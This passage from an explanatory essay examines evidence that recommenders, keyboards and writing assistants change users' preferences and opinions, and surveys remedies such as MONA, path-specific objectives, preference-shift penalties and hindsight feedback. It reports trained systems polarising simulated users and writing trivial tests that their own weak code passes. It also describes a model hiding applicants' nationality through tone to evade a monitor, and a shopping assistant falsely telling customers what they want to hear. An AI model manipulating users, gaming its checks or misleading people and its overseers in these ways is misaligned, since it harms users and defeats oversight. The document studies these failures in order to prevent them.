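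In another test, the learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the squared error immediately, but later removed the other number's whole variance from the error. Plain learners did not exploit this effect either, but large populations under selection often did.

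### A simulated news site

To see what this might mean for a product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When a reader arrives, a small neural network picks the top article, and the reader clicks on an article based on her interests. By design, her interest in the top article's topic always grows, and the more that article interests her, the more likely readers of her type are to come back.

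The team ran the simulation 20 times with selection and 20 times without, using 20 learners each time. Selection copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

Readers drift in this simulation under any recommender, because its designers built the drift in. Selection added to that drift only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection was associated with less drift than plain training at the same accuracy. If real systems behave similarly, a company could test a weak early version, find no sign of the problem, and encounter it later in a stronger one. The result also depends on the simulation's settings. It held when the types of reader started out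 about equally common and when the readership changed faster than readers' interests.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its surroundings, another learner gets the benefit. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of the plain learners, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

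On the simulated news site, context swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this problem, because the copies become less alike as their readers change, so the best recommendation in one copy may be a poor one in another.

### Choosing a release is a selection step

Many companies choose what to release by A/B test, and by the same reasoning this is a selection step, even though few of them train products by copying the best fifth of a thousand learners. A version that changes its users can win a long enough test, as the writing assistant's stock phrases can, because users normally stay with the version they were given. This can happen even if every version learned only from immediate feedback. The next round of training then starts from the winner.

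The game gives a rough idea of how long the test has to be. Suppose one version always defects and another always cooperates, and both start with users whose last experience was a defection. After one step, the defector is ahead, with −1/2 to the cooperator's −1. After two steps, both have −1. The cooperator leads by 1/2 after the third step, and its lead grows by 1/2 with each step after that.

This kind of selection is probably much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which needed large populations and frequent rounds to produce a strong effect. OpenAI's engineers A/B tested only a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT before the flattering update, and the results of many such tests must depend on ordinary differences in quality. Still, an engineer who checks only that every version was trained on immediate rewards will overlook the selection between versions. A company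 could imitate context swapping by moving users to a different version every day, but then the test would also miss legitimate long-term benefits, such as users learning from a version how to use the product better.

### A recommender that learns to polarise

A learner with a long horizon doesn't need selection to find the strategy, since later clicks count towards its reward from the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied this case in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). User tampering is preference shaping that a learner adopts because it raises the learner's own reward. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it chooses differently than it would have learned to in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Identifying user tampering therefore requires a comparison with the same training process without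 the effect on users, not just evidence that users changed.

In their simulation, the recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earns a reward. Training used five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
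| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, she becomes more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a limit of 75%. Left-wing posts have the corresponding effect on right-wing users, and the centrist doesn't react to either. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this simplified rule on research in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more polarised.

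They trained the recommender with basic Q-learning, which is certain to reach the best policy eventually, so that a failure to tamper couldn't be put down to poor training. For the two left-wing users, the policy it learned has three phases:

1. Profiling: during roughly the first quarter of the posts, it shows mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks reveal which way the user leans.
2. Polarising: during the second quarter, it shows mainly right-wing posts, although she seldom clicks on them.
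3. Satisfying: for the remaining half, it shows mainly left-wing posts, which she now clicks on more often.

Right-wing users get the same pattern with the political sides reversed. The centrist user, whom no post can polarise, mostly gets centrist posts. The three phases also appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

The middle phase loses clicks but leads to a larger gain later. With the strong left user, a right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one, so seven of them lose 2.1 clicks. The system recovers these over the last 15 posts if the seven posts raise her click rate by 14 percentage points, from 40% to 54%. If they raise it to the 75% limit, the last 15 posts bring in 5.25 extra clicks.

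Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with a crude baseline that picks sources at random for the first ten posts, then sticks to the source with the best record so far. The baseline earned a similar reward. It polarises users a little as a side effect, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. When Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender, it still repeatedly learned the tampering policy.

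They take this as a reason for more concern, since training led to the unsafe policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. That seems right, because a thorough optimiser will take a small advantage as readily as a large one. But the comparison is also hopeful, because if tampering adds so little, a company that ruled it out would lose few clicks.

These results depend on the rule that opposing posts polarise people, and the evidence for it is mixed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, note that large field experiments have found both more and less polarisation after people saw more content from the other party. If readers instead drift towards whatever they see, the most rewarding strategy would be different, perhaps closer to repeating stock phrases. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe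 their environment as highly abstracted and would like to see tests with more sources, longer sessions and the deep learning methods that companies use. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for manipulating users, but says the work isn't meant to prove that this is happening now or that current methods could do it.

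### Keyboards and writing assistants

Experiments with real people show that even simple interfaces can change what their users do. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people each wrote captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. The keyboard always displayed three suggested words for four of the captions, displayed them only when its language model was confident for another four, and displayed none for the rest. The order varied between people. The team counted a word as predictable if the model would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard displayed the suggestions.

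| Suggestions | Unpredictable words per caption | Total words | Share of predictable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 14.6 | 55% |
| Only when confident | 5.8 | 13.4 | 57% |
| Always | 5.5 | 13.9 | 61% |

With suggestions, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption. They might write "man" where they would otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player", and they seem to have used fewer colour words. They did this even though the instructions asked for specific captions and offered a bonus for the best ones. Arnold and colleagues suggest that people sometimes accept a common word in place of a rarer one, and sometimes skip a word because the keyboard already suggests the one after it. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" may leave out "green" after seeing "tennis" suggested.

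People still liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with no suggestions 20 times. They had some reason for this preference, since suggestions sped up typing for most of them and came with far fewer typing errors.

The experiment measured writing while the suggestions were on the screen, so it can't show that anyone's habits changed. If a habit had carried over to the captions people wrote without suggestions, the measured difference would have been smaller. Arnold and colleagues also warn that commercial keyboards may not have effects of this kind or size.

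Writing assistants that suggest whole sentences can affect users' opinions as well as their wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

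People were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good if their assistant favoured it, and about twice as likely to argue that it is bad if their assistant was critical. Convenience explains part of this effect, since the people who finished fastest were the most affected. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help.

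In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the opposite direction, so merely having an assistant can't explain the shift. These are small effects for a single writing task of about six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with only 10% of those who agreed with it.

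People took the survey in the same session, so the shift may have faded by the next day. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made the slant strong to find out what such a system could do. It is also uncertain how the assistant shifted people's opinions. The gap was there from the first sentence, whereas if good arguments had gradually persuaded people, their sentences should have moved closer to the assistant's view as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

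Several of the same researchers have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warnings about bias made little difference. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and says it occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. If so, a log of accepted suggestions would not capture all of the influence.

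People's judgments can shift even when they aren't writing. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with it also increased the bias in their own judgments.

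### What feed experiments have found

Russell had social media feeds in mind, and the evidence on them is less consistent. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The results, published in 2023, showed that these users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party didn't detectably change after either two weeks or three months.

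A Twitter experiment in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* did find an immediate effect. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. It is unclear whether such feelings last. The paper also points out that Meta's experiment could not capture one indirect effect. An algorithm that favours angry posts gives people a reason to write more of them, and everyone then reads those posts, including people with chronological feeds.

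In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they read. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the opposing political party or undemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others for one week, while two control groups kept their usual feeds.

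| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Share of posts that users liked (control → treatment) | 5.0% → 4.2% | 4.5% → 5.5% |
| Daily sessions (control → treatment) | 1.53 → 1.49 | 1.65 → 1.53 |

Both changes in warmth are only just statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues compare each to about three years of the long-term trend in American public opinion, but this comparison reflects the slowness of the trend as much as the size of the changes. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey after the experiment. None of the differences in engagement were significant.

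*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the platform's own algorithm. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 1,200 had been using the chronological feed before and about 3,760 the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table shows how people who switched differed, in percentage points, from those who stayed with their old feed.

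| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects in the first column are significant. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The algorithm had no measurable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues are easier to move than political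 identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Switching the algorithm off had no effect even though that part of the sample was three times as large, so a lack of data is an unlikely reason. Gauthier and colleagues found a better explanation. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was off. Some of the lasting change may therefore be in the list of accounts users follow rather than in their minds. This could also help to explain the null result at Meta, where users had been using the algorithm long before the researchers removed it. But Meta's algorithm may also have had weaker political effects than X's.

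### Whether the change pays

These experiments show that interfaces can change what users write, think and follow, which supports the part of Russell's claim about people. His claim that algorithms cause such changes because doing so raises their score needs different evidence.

| System | Did it learn from users' responses? | Did changing users raise its score? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive keyboard | No, the model was fixed | It had no score, but its predictions came true more often |
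| Slanted writing assistant | No, researchers chose the slant | Not tested |
| Rearranged X feed | No, researchers chose the rule | No significant change in engagement |
| X's own algorithm | Yes | Engagement rose, for unknown reasons |
| Simulated recommender | Yes | Yes, by the rules of the simulation |

The keyboard comes closest to Russell's description of a user who becomes more predictable. The share of words that the same language model could predict was six percentage points higher when people saw its suggestions. A company that judged the keyboard by this number would record an improvement, although the model was no better. But the keyboard didn't learn from the number, so its suggestions can't have been chosen to raise it.

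The writing assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment shows why a system might learn to leave people's opinions alone. People accepted more suggestions when the assistant already shared their view. If an assistant were rewarded for acceptance, it could therefore gain by persuading the user or by adopting her opinion. Adopting her opinion would raise acceptance immediately, while persuading her would mean making suggestions she is likely to reject now in return for a small shift in her opinion later. The assistant would therefore probably learn to agree first. Persuasion would have an advantage mainly where the system can't adapt to each person, or where one opinion is much easier to serve than another.

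Engagement in the rearranged feed does not settle whether Russell is right. People shown more hostile posts came to feel colder towards the other party but did not engage significantly more, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect would be small. These people liked posts about 22% more often than their control group, and people shown fewer hostile posts liked posts about 16% less often than theirs. With 1,256 people, differences of this size can be chance, but a platform with millions of users could detect much smaller ones and optimise for them. Even a clear rise in engagement would not show that users had changed, because the groups saw different posts, and people may click more on hostile posts without having become more hostile themselves.

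A rival explanation for why so many people regret the time they spend on these platforms is that their preferences were inconsistent before any algorithm influenced them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms make a mistake when they infer what people want from what they do. Someone may open an app on impulse and wish afterwards that she hadn't, and a platform that counts her clicks serves the impulse. It exploits a fixed weakness without needing to change her. The Twitter experiment in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* fits this explanation well, since people didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them. If the algorithm had reshaped their tastes to suit its selection, they ought to have liked those tweets more.

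X's algorithm is the only deployed learner in the table, and both engagement and opinions changed under it. The feed may have held people's attention with livelier posts and shifted their opinions as a side effect. Or the shift in opinions may itself have increased engagement, because a user who now follows a dozen activists has more reasons to come back. Gauthier and colleagues' design can't separate these explanations. Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition implies a test that would compare the feed's ranking with the one the same training would have produced if posts had no influence on opinions. So far, only simulations have come close to making this comparison.

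How far Russell's claim applies also depends on how a platform trains its algorithm. An algorithm that learns only to predict the next click has an incentive to change users, but that incentive stays mostly hidden, as it did for the myopic learners, unless the choice between versions of the algorithm reveals it. If the algorithm instead learns by reinforcement to maximise clicks over weeks or months, later clicks from changed users count directly towards its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use this second kind of recommender.

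## Removing the incentive and detecting the effect

Engineers at Cursor and Meta adjusted particular rewards in response to the tricks they found, and OpenAI can now block a release over testers' doubts. These fixes depend on somebody noticing the problem first, which is hardest when the users have changed. Researchers have therefore proposed more general changes to training that would reduce a system's incentive to change or mislead people.

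### A shorter horizon

The simplest remedy is to reward each output only for the response it gets straight away. A learner normally multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k before adding it to the total, and a myopic learner sets γ to 0. The writing assistant doesn't need to go that far. Its stock phrases start with 30% acceptance, against 40% for imitation. Each showing adds 5 percentage points to every later acceptance rate, for up to ten showings, so the habit repays the initial 10-point loss only if

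0.05(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰) > 0.10

This requires a γ above about 0.67. Below that, the assistant has no reason to set out to change the writer.

The assistant may still change her preferences by accident, and the length of its horizon affects how easily this happens. A fully myopic assistant switches to stock phrases once it has shown them three times by chance. An assistant that counts the next four rounds in full also starts with imitation, which earns 1.6 acceptances over those rounds, compared with 1.5 for stock phrases. But it switches after showing stock phrases just once by chance, because four rounds of them then earn 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.50 = 1.7.

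A short horizon doesn't prevent tricks that pay off immediately, such as flattery. It can also make a product worse. According to sysdesign-wiki, an online reference for software engineers, Pinterest reported in 2026 that it had tried removing the component that adds variety to its home feed. People saved more posts on the first day, so a myopic learner would have kept the change, but the effect had turned negative by the second week.

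Some companies are moving towards longer horizons for this reason. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* describes how engineers on a platform with billions of users looked for behaviours that predict more frequent visits five months later. They then rewarded a recommender for those behaviours, and live experiments supported the approach. But people may visit more often because the service is good or because it has given them a habit, so such a reward can restore the incentive that a short horizon removes.

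### Approval instead of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon and supply the foresight separately. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state s, the learner picks the action a that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

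A myopic assistant would never teach idioms to the student of English who at first accepts 30% of idiomatic phrases and 40% of phrases in her own style. If a language teacher thinks the idioms will help her and gives them an approval bonus of 0.15, their score rises to 0.45, above the 0.40 for her own style, so the assistant suggests them. The teacher would give no such bonus to empty stock phrases, so the assistant would have no reason to promote those.

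The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited early steps with later rewards. In one task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs then passed. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of high-quality ones.

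In another task, the model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decision.

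This protection depends on how the overseer forms her estimate. When the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary, the hidden signals came back, because a summary could then earn approval by steering that model.

MONA also can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. Training with MONA also no longer finds good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers advise against using it on today's systems, for which they consider monitoring and patching sufficient. If a user's thumbs-up in an interface serves as the overseer's approval, a persuasive reply can earn it in one step. Someone other than the user would have to judge the outputs, and for a product like Tab, with 400 million requests a day, that would mean using another model.

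### Rewarding outputs as if the user had not changed

A path-specific objective leaves the horizon alone and removes one source of reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, Z. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are their example. The learner then maximises

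U_{π, Z_ā, a}

which is the utility of taking action a now and following policy π afterwards, calculated as if Z had developed the way it would have under some default action ā.

In the notation used for the writing assistant, this becomes

J_path(π) = E[ r(ū₀, y₀) + r(ū₁, y₁) + … + r(ū_{T−1}, y_{T−1}) ], where ū_{t+1} = f(ū_t, ȳ_t)

Here ȳ_t is what a default assistant would have shown, and ū_t is the writer as she would be if she had used it. If the default is imitation, this writer never gets used to stock phrases, so stock phrases score lower than imitation over 20 rounds, as they do under J_fixed.

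The simplest default is to assume the user's preferences stay as they were at the start, which turns J_path into J_fixed. But suppose the writer takes a job where stock phrases are customary, and would now accept half of them without any influence from the assistant. Under the fixed assumption, the system still estimates the acceptance rate at 30% and keeps choosing imitation, whereas simulating how her preferences would have changed without the assistant should give 50% and lead it to switch away from imitation.

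Farquhar and colleagues tested three kinds of default on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary. All three slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but ended with more of it. None of the three defaults stopped the drift, which is built into the simulation and occurred even with random recommendations.

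The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, which the researchers admit is hard to prove. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change a reader can still radicalise her if the article that best suits her present views has that effect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans object to the frozen version, proposed earlier by Everitt and colleagues, because somebody has to supply the model of the unchanged user. If a reader became interested in politics on her own, a recommender with an outdated model would still show her very little of it. To keep the model current, its makers would need to know how her preferences would have developed without the system, but all her recorded behaviour comes from when the system was influencing her.

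The objection is serious, and the theory supports it. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, no experiment can identify the quantity the learner should maximise. That quantity depends on the world having responded to the new outputs while the user's preferences have responded to the default ones, and no real user is ever in that situation. Designers must therefore rely on assumptions or a simulator. For a single output, though, a company can measure what it needs by showing a stock phrase to a writer who has had the default assistant until now and recording whether she accepts it.

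### Penalising the change itself

Instead of ignoring changes in users, training can count them as a cost. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a procedure with three stages:

1. Train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. It estimates each user's preferences at every step, and how those preferences move, from an assumed rule that links preferences to choices.
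2. Run the network forward with a new recommender in place of the old one, feeding its simulated choices back in, to predict how people would change before anyone deploys the new system.
3. Specify some "safe" ways for preferences to develop, and penalise the recommender for departing from them.

They use two safe developments. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the user saw a random selection of content, which the researchers call the natural shift. Let E_now be the value of the chosen items to the user as she has become, E_start their value by her initial preferences, and E_nat their value by her natural ones. The penalty for each departure is the difference between E_now and the safe value. If the designer subtracts a third of each difference, the objective is

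E_now − ⅓(E_now − E_start) − ⅓(E_now − E_nat) = ⅓(E_now + E_start + E_nat)

so the three versions of the user get an equal say. These are the weights that the researchers chose.

They tested the idea on simulated users who adjust their preferences towards whatever they expect to see. Some preferences made users more predictable, and so more rewarding to serve. The table shows average totals when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

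| | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the user as she has become | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by her natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, from content that users would have found worthless by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left users' preferences much closer to where they had started.

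Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the higher sum shows that the training worked, but not whether the sum measures what is good for people.

In practice, a company would have to rely on the learned network for both training and evaluation. The penalty still worked when the recommender was trained on the network's simulated users. When tested on the true simulated users, the penalized recommender scored 15.52, while one trained the same way without the penalty scored 3.36. But the network estimated the unpenalized recommender's score at 7.17, more than double the true value. Although the network ranked the two correctly, it greatly understated the harm done by the unpenalized one, so a company that used a pass mark based on such estimates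 could release a harmful system.

The hardest decision is the baseline. Using a user's initial preferences penalises any growth, and randomly selected content isn't really a natural condition. The researchers would prefer to know how a user would develop if she could see and consider everything on offer, and they use random content as a stand-in. In the writing assistant's case, random content would be a poor stand-in. An assistant that chose between stock phrases and imitation at random, with equal probability, would show about ten stock phrases in 20 rounds. The writer would then accept about 76% of them on average, so the habit would look almost entirely natural against that baseline.

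One way around this is to have people judge the predicted changes instead of measuring a distance. A user could see a forecast of how her interests would change and say whether she wants that, before any of the content has influenced her. This suits the view that her own wishes about her preferences should count, but it assumes the forecast is accurate and she can understand it.

### Asking after the consequences

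Many misleading outputs get good ratings only because users rate them before seeing the consequences. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot has booked her flight is satisfied until she reaches the airport. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which raters judge an output during training after seeing a simulation of its outcome.

If U is the user's eventual utility and s the true state of the world, an immediate rating and a later one reflect different averages:

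V_foresight = E_{s∼b}[ U ] and V_hindsight = E_{s∼P}[ U ]

Here, b is what the user believes after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise V_foresight by making her too optimistic. P comes from a separate world model, so the chatbot can't influence P as long as that model doesn't use the conversation to estimate what is true.

The main test used a shopping assistant. A simulated customer asked about three products whose features only the assistant could see, and decided whether to buy one. In the hindsight version, she then learned whether the product met her requirement. Another language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, which supplied 10,000 training examples. When the feedback was immediate, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none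 of the three had. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told her that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told her the truth.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one or the other of the trained assistants. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. The regret rate was based on whether buyers chose to return what they had bought.

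| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings differed by no more than chance would explain, so an A/B test using those ratings could not have distinguished them. This is strong evidence from real people that the timing of feedback matters, although they were shopping for invented products with requirements the researchers had assigned. Training with hindsight reduced flattery only slightly. On a general test of sycophancy, the rate was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

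Asking users for feedback later works when the outcome shows them their mistake, as when a buyer finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. It is unreliable when the system has changed the user, because the changed user gives the rating. A writer who has grown used to stock phrases will rate them highly a year later, and so would Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) lists related options for online platforms, including surveys and signals that take users deliberate effort to give. These may avoid rewarding impulses, but they have the same weakness.

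The MONA paper argues directly against hindsight. Its loan experiment showed that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step tricks, so Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep outcomes out of the reward and deal with sycophancy by other means. They are mainly concerned with future systems of superhuman ability. A shopping assistant that answers a few questions is more likely to make a false promise than to carry out a multi-step trick, and hindsight addresses false promises directly. Their warning applies better to an agent that works for days and could affect the evidence someone will later use to judge the outcome.

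### Measuring the task where the system has no influence

Each of these methods leaves room for unintended effects, so a company also needs a way to detect them. One way is to measure performance on the intended task using data that the system can't influence. The makers of the writing assistant could ask some writers to note what the next sentence should say before any suggestion appears. A reader who doesn't know which version made the suggestion could then check whether it matches the note. About 400 sentences from each version would be enough to distinguish a 30% match rate from a 40% one. The test could therefore show that stock phrases are worse even when writers accept 80% of them.

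The order matters, because a suggestion can alter what the writer thinks she meant. The reader should also be someone who hasn't used the assistant, and the scores should stay out of the training data. If the assistant were rewarded for them, training would start to favor sentences that fool the reader. The programming experiment with MONA shows how useful a separate measure can be, because the programs looked excellent on tests the model had written itself, and only tests it had no part in writing showed how bad they were.

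### Comparing long-exposed users with fresh ones

A separate measure of quality still doesn't show whether people have changed. To find out, a company can compare two groups using the same version on the same day, when only one group has been using it for a long time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains the method Google developed for doing this in search advertising.

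Running an A/B test for longer didn't work. The immediate difference between two versions varies with the season and other updates, and this variation can hide the slower change in users. Google's first solution was to add a "post-period" after the test, in which both groups get the same version. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups experienced during the test. But the result arrives only at the end, often after several months.

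The second solution gives results while the experiment is still running. Every day, a program picks a new random group from a large pool of people who normally get the old version, and shows them the new version for that day only. The engineers compare this group with people who have had the new version throughout. Both groups see the same version that day, so differences in their behaviour reflect their different histories.

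With this method, the engineers tracked how ten changes to the system affected people's willingness to click on ads. Willingness rose or fell towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the full paper on the work, attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked before. Bad ads taught them to ignore ads in general. Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short tests might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money.

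This worked on a live product, but Google had a commercial reason to look for the effect, because it loses money when users learn to ignore ads. Its figures improve, however, when writers learn to accept stock phrases. The engineers also found it much harder to model the effects of user interface changes than those of ad quality.

For the writing assistant, the comparison gives these acceptance rates:

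| | Shown stock phrases today | Shown imitation today |
|---|---|---|
| Long exposed to stock phrases | 80% | 40% |
| Fresh | 30% | 40% |

An ordinary long A/B test compares exposed writers who get stock phrases (80%) with writers who get imitation (40%), and reports a gain of 40 points. The fresh writers make it possible to divide this into two parts:

80 − 40 = (30 − 40) + (80 − 30) = −10 + 50

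Stock phrases do 10 points worse than imitation for writers the system hasn't changed, and 50 points come from changing the writers. This separates learning writers' preferences from steering them, using measurements on real people and no model of their psychology.

The company has to count only the first suggestion shown to each fresh writer, because the showings themselves change what writers accept. In this example the change is complete after ten showings, which a busy writer might see in a morning. If the company averaged over each fresh writer's first ten suggestions, the group would accept 52.5% and the measured change would shrink from 50 points to 27.5.

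### What the comparison misses

Some people will leave before the comparison, which can distort its result. Suppose half of 1,000 writers accept 50% of stock phrases and the other half accept 10%, for an average of 30%. If 400 of the second group get annoyed and quit, the average among the remaining writers is 43%, although nobody's behavior has changed. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) calls this survivorship bias, and also warns about experiments that identify people by browser cookies, which don't last. A company should therefore report how many people left each group being compared, along with the results for those who stayed.

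A difference between the groups also doesn't show that anything bad happened. The student who has learned what English idioms mean and the other writer both go from 30% to 80%. To tell them apart, the company needs the separate check on whether the accepted sentences say what the writer meant. That check works less well for a news feed, because nobody can look up the right opinion.

A large effect on a small group of users can be hard to see in an average. If a chatbot changes only 2% of its users, by 50 percentage points each, the overall rate moves by one percentage point. By a common rule of thumb, detecting this takes about 34,000 people in each group, and even then the average doesn't show which people changed. Effects that spread from person to person are even harder to detect. If everyone's emails fill up with stock phrases, the fresh writers will get used to them too, and the difference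 between the groups will shrink as the influence grows.

Another problem is that the assistant also adapts to the writer over months of use, so she may accept more suggestions because it has a better model of her. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. The writing assistant's company could show both groups the same saved suggestions, so that only the writers differ.

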